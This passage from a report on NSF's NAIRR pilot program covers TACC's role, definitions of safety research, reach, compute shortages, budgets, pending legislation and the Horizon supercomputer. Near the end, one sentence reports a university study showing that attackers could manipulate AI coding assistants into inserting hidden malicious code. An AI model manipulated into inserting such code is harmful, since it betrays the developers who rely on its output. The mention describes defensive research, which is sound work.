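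The first call defined trustworthy AI more broadly, to include testing and evaluating AI systems and making them more accurate and reliable. Of the three projects, only *Knot So Simple* would fit, because it offers a way to test whether a skill carries over to harder problems. But most research on improving AI models could qualify under this definition, so counting projects this way would reveal little about how much public computing went to preventing harm from AI.

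An even looser method would count every award made under the first call as safety research because of the call's title. This would include Bhattacharya's pandemic project and Witharana's maps of the Arctic. The count would reflect how the government labeled its program rather than what the researchers studied.

The label soon changed. Columbia University listed five of the pilot's focus areas for its researchers: "AI safety, reliability, security, and privacy"; health; farming and infrastructure; manufacturing; and the environment. A cancer project could then fully match the pilot's priorities without any connection to AI safety.

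Three projects are too few for a reliable percentage under any of these definitions. TACC may have had as many as 12 awards in the first round alone, and some of them could have been among the projects on language model safety, privacy or deepfakes. Still, TACC's share of the pilot's safety research was probably smaller than NCSA's, at least in 2024. NCSA hosted most of the first round's NSF-supported projects, and much of that round's safety work involved language models, which were poorly suited to Frontera's small GPUs. Vista removed that limitation, so the early awards are a weak guide to what TACC supported from 2025 on.

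## What the pilot showed about public computing for AI

NSF has published more about the pilot as a whole than about any one provider's part in it, and most of it covers how many people the pilot reached. There is less evidence about what those people achieved with the computing time or how much more they needed.

### Reach

After 18 months the pilot had connected over 400 research teams and educators in 48 states with computers, data or models, according to NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025). NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* later reported a total of more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students across all 50 states.

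In September 2026, NSF counted over 800 research projects in the pilot, while *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations* (Bruch, 2026) counted about 900 research teams and educators. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because one team can have several projects, and a count of research projects would not include someone who used the pilot only to teach a course.

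The totals of 400 and 900 both count teams and educators, so they give a rough idea of growth. The pilot added about 22 a month in its first year and a half, and about 42 a month in the year after that. The pilot is still small by the standards of academic supercomputing. Stanzione says TACC alone serves about 3,000 projects a year.

### What users achieved

Tess DeBlanc-Knowles of NSF named two main signs of success for the pilot, according to AIP, which covers science policy: the number of underserved researchers it reached and the variety of projects they completed. The totals above don't list underserved researchers separately, and they include projects still running.

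Individual users describe large benefits. Feng Liu of the Stevens Institute of Technology develops AI models that help doctors locate the part of the brain where a patient's seizures begin. His group used to train large models on a few GPUs of its own. Liu said in Government Technology's *2 Years Into NAIRR Pilot, Shared Infrastructure Boosts AI Innovation* that computing time from the pilot cut training from a few weeks to a few days, which helped the group finish a paper. Hongbo Zhang of Middle Tennessee State University, who works on humanoid robots for farms, needed more computing power than the campus had and got it from the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center.

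These accounts make it plausible that the pilot sped up research, but they lack a comparison group. Without the pilot, Liu might have rented GPUs or applied to ACCESS, the older NSF program, and finished the paper a little later. Journalists and NSF also tend to pick projects that went well. A better test would compare how much teams published in the few years after their requests narrowly passed or narrowly failed review.

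In its evaluation plan for fiscal year 2026, NSF proposed to study either the lessons or the early outcomes of the pilot in one priority area, using interviews, documents and descriptive methods. Such a study can show which parts of the program users liked, but not how much of their work would have happened without the pilot.

### Demand and shortage

The most direct way to measure unmet demand would be to compare the computing hours researchers requested with the hours they received, but NSF's headline totals include neither figure. The comparison could still mislead, because applicants may request more than they need if they expect a cut, or request little because they know time is scarce.

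The indirect evidence points to a shortage. Stanzione says TACC's machines are in use essentially 100% of the time. Users of its four largest systems submit a new job every 7.5 seconds, and by Stanzione's estimate TACC would need 80,000 servers, costing $2 billion, to run every job without a wait. Stanzione has an interest in a bigger TACC, and most of these jobs are unrelated to the pilot, although pilot projects joined the same queues.

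Richer universities have the problem too. Chaouki Abdallah of Georgia Tech, which was spending around $200 million a year on AI-related research, said that even there it was hard to keep up with demand for computing, AIP reported. The National Academies' *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge*, a 2026 study that NSF commissioned, found that the number of researchers who rely on such systems and the cost of hardware are rising faster than public investment. Michael Norman, who had helped design NAIRR as a member of its task force, was on the study committee.

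The pilot had only part of its GPUs' time, so counting the GPUs overstates its computing supply. *The NAIRR Pilot Estimating Compute*, an early analysis from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, put the combined peak speed of the pilot's machines at 3.77 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, equal to about 5,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs. The time set aside for pilot projects came to roughly 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, the equivalent of just under ten days on all the machines at full speed.

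Some researchers needed guidance as well as more GPUs. Sandra Gesing, who heads an association of research software engineers, told Government Technology that newcomers often don't know which resource to try first. Preston Smith, who runs Purdue University's computing center, said experienced supercomputer users and scientists just learning to apply AI need different kinds of help. NSF had already invited proposals for outreach and training aimed at new researchers.

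Researchers also need money for staff, which the pilot did not provide. Starting in April 2025, NSF terminated many existing grants, including some on deepfake detection, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*. Deepfake detection was among the subjects of the pilot's first awards. A team that loses its grant may be unable to use free computing time because it cannot pay people to run the experiments.

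### Dependence on donors

Companies supplied a large part of the pilot's resources. Voltage Park, a cloud company, pledged one million hours on H100 GPUs (*5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources*, 2025). At the speed per H100 implied by CSET's estimate, that is about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, equal to 85% of CSET's early total for the pilot. A single company could therefore nearly double the pilot's original supply of computing, and the pilot would lose a great deal of computing if such a company left.

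The paused cloud offers from Nvidia, Amazon and Google show how this can happen. Dahan and colleagues gave no reason for the pauses in January 2026. The companies may have promised only two years of support, since the pilot was originally due to end that month, or projects may have used up the credits.

At least one of the offers may be available again. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), an article from a company that sells grant-writing software, described Nvidia's contribution in September as a minimum of four servers for at least a month. But it dates the White House's AI Action Plan to July 2026, a year too late, and its description of Nvidia's offer could also be out of date. The status of Amazon's and Google's offers is even less clear.

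### Budgets

The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) proposed a program much larger than the pilot. It would cost $2.6 billion over six years, of which $2.25 billion would pay for computers, data and other resources. The government would invest $750 million every two years and use each set of resources for six years, so some of the hardware would always be new.

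The pilot's cost is hard to state because most of the support was in kind, including time on supercomputers that NSF was already paying for. Nvidia and Microsoft together pledged $50 million at the launch, about 2% of the sum in the Task Force's plan.

The table compares the plan with current spending. NSF (2026) gave the 2025 figure for its Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, which funds most of the agency's research computing. The cost of the Leadership-Class Computing Facility, which TACC is building with separate construction money, comes from NSF's *FY 2026 Budget Request to Congress*.

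| | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Task Force plan: resources | $2.25 billion over six years | $375 million |
| Task Force plan: operating organization | $330–390 million over six years | $55–65 million |
| NAIRR Operations Center | $35 million over five years | $7 million |
| NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure | $249 million in fiscal 2025 | $249 million |
| Leadership-Class Computing Facility | $457 million to build | one-time cost |

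The Task Force wanted to spend more on NAIRR's resources each year than NSF's whole cyberinfrastructure office spent in 2025. NSF could not have funded the plan by moving money within that office and would have needed a large new appropriation from Congress.

The Operations Center gets between 11% and 13% of what the Task Force thought an operator would need. The difference is not explained by NSF's rule against using the money to buy or run the computers that researchers use, because the Task Force also expected other organizations to run most of the hardware. It may be partly because NSF still pays other teams to run some of the pilot's operations, which the center will take over gradually. The Task Force had also set aside $5 million a year for outside evaluation, almost as much as the center's entire annual budget.

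### The bill in Congress

Congress has not yet made NAIRR permanent. On June 25, 2026, the House science committee voted 29–0 to send H.R. 2385, the CREATE AI Act, to the full House. As of early September, LegiScan's *US HB2385* (2025) listed no further action.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026) would give NAIRR a legal basis but no specific amount of money. NSF's director would establish NAIRR if the director "determines" that the pilot was successful. The text doesn't define success, so the director, whose agency ran the pilot, would both choose the standard and apply it. The director could also charge fees, as long as there was a free tier and the main purpose remained research. The operator would have to publish a review of NAIRR's performance every year.

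The bill lists three purposes for NAIRR: AI research, workforce skills and greater research capacity. The Task Force had a fourth goal, to advance trustworthy AI, and NSF still has a similar one. The bill does require safety and trustworthiness training for new users and a safety review of NAIRR's resources. Those provisions govern how people use the resource and would not require NSF to reserve any computing time for safety research.

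Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsors H.R. 2385, is also working with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a broader draft that could give NAIRR a second route through Congress. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the draft would put NAIRR into law, set safety rules for the most advanced models, and override many state AI laws. A fight over state laws could hold up NAIRR if its supporters relied on that bill alone.

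### TACC and the Operations Center

NSF wanted the Operations Center's leaders to come from one organization if possible, with at most one other institution filling gaps in expertise. TACC is the second institution. Four of the five leaders, including the director, Frank Würthwein, work at the San Diego Supercomputer Center. The fifth, Maytal Dahan of TACC, is a co-principal investigator and so shares formal responsibility for the award.

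TACC's main technical contribution will be the website through which researchers find and use resources. Dahan told Bruch that the site would build on two TACC products, Core Portal and Tapis. Core Portal is software for making research websites, and Tapis lets such a site start jobs and move files on remote computers. A scientist could do much of this work in a browser, without learning each center's commands. That would help with the confusion Gesing described if the portal also guides newcomers to a suitable machine.

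TACC now helps run the service through which researchers find computers, and it owns some of those computers. NSF limits this conflict of interest by barring the center from holding the competitions that decide which resources get funding. But the center will coordinate the providers, and NSF has asked it to plan how to take over the pilot's other functions. If those include matching projects to machines, the center will need clear rules on who may take part in decisions that involve TACC or San Diego.

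NSF will review the center's performance after 24 months, in about September 2028. The center must set up a user forum whose members elect its chair and board, which gives researchers a formal way to complain about the service before the review.

### Horizon

The University of Texas announced on November 17, 2026 that Horizon, TACC's successor to Frontera, had opened to early users. Horizon has 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, more than six times as many GPUs as Vista, and each is much faster than Vista's. *Horizon Opens to Early Users* (Yarbrough, 2026) reports that it ranks 24th among the world's supercomputers on a standard test and first among those at American universities. TACC will add the CPU nodes in early 2027. Until then, researchers who relied on Frontera's CPUs must use smaller machines, because Frontera has already closed.

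Horizon's peak speed on 16-bit numbers is 20 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. This figure probably assumes a mode that skips zeros in a model's calculations. Most training can't use that mode, so 10 × 10¹⁸ is a safer estimate. Even at that rate, Horizon could match CSET's early total for the pilot's computing in under four days.

NAIRR projects seem likely to get some of Horizon's time, because TACC's *LCCF Allocations* limits researchers to leading one Horizon project, whether they get it directly from TACC or "through the NAIRR program". The rule doesn't specify how much time NAIRR projects will get. Granted describes a partnership track that gives selected teams access to thousands of the facility's GPUs, which would suit a few large projects better than newcomers.

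The direct route is also for large projects. The smallest early award is 125,000 service units over six months. One unit is an hour on a node with two GPUs, so the award equals 250,000 GPU-hours, five times the Delta award that NYU Tandon announced. Applicants also needed existing peer-reviewed research funding. TACC plans smaller start-up and classroom awards once Horizon is in full production.

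### Are public machines too small to matter?

The case against public machines is that companies have far larger ones. When Elon Musk's company xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025, it said it had used a cluster of 200,000 GPUs for training. That is 50 times as many as Horizon has, and xAI had them more than a year before Horizon opened. Most of xAI's chips were older and slower than Horizon's, so its cluster had perhaps 20 times the computing power, but companies have kept building since.

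The gap is much wider for an individual team, because researchers have to share Horizon. The largest early award, 500,000 service units, is enough to run about 230 GPUs nonstop for six months. The Task Force warned in 2023 that progress at the frontier of AI often depends on computing power available only to well-funded organizations, and the pilot did not change that.

A lot of safety research doesn't require a frontier-sized cluster. A team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette used pilot computing to test whether an attacker could manipulate AI coding assistants into adding hidden malicious code to their output. NSF reported that the team found this was a real risk. The 10,000 GPU-hours for Florida Atlantic University's safety project amount to about 14 GPUs running for a month. This kind of work needs models that researchers can download and alter, and enough GPUs to repeat the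 experiments.

The Task Force distinguished between capacity, the ability to serve many users, and capability, the ability to train very demanding models. The pilot mostly provided capacity. Capacity is useful for finding flaws in existing open models, but less useful for studying problems that appear only in the largest systems, and companies keep the most advanced of those private.

Horizon would add some capability. Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text, in the training data. If the chips run at 40% of the lower peak speed, the largest early award provides about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, enough to train a model with 70 billion parameters on more than 8 trillion tokens. That is in the range of the open models that companies released in 2023 and 2024. An academic team could then study how a flaw develops during training using a full record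 of the data, which companies seldom publish even for models that anyone can download.
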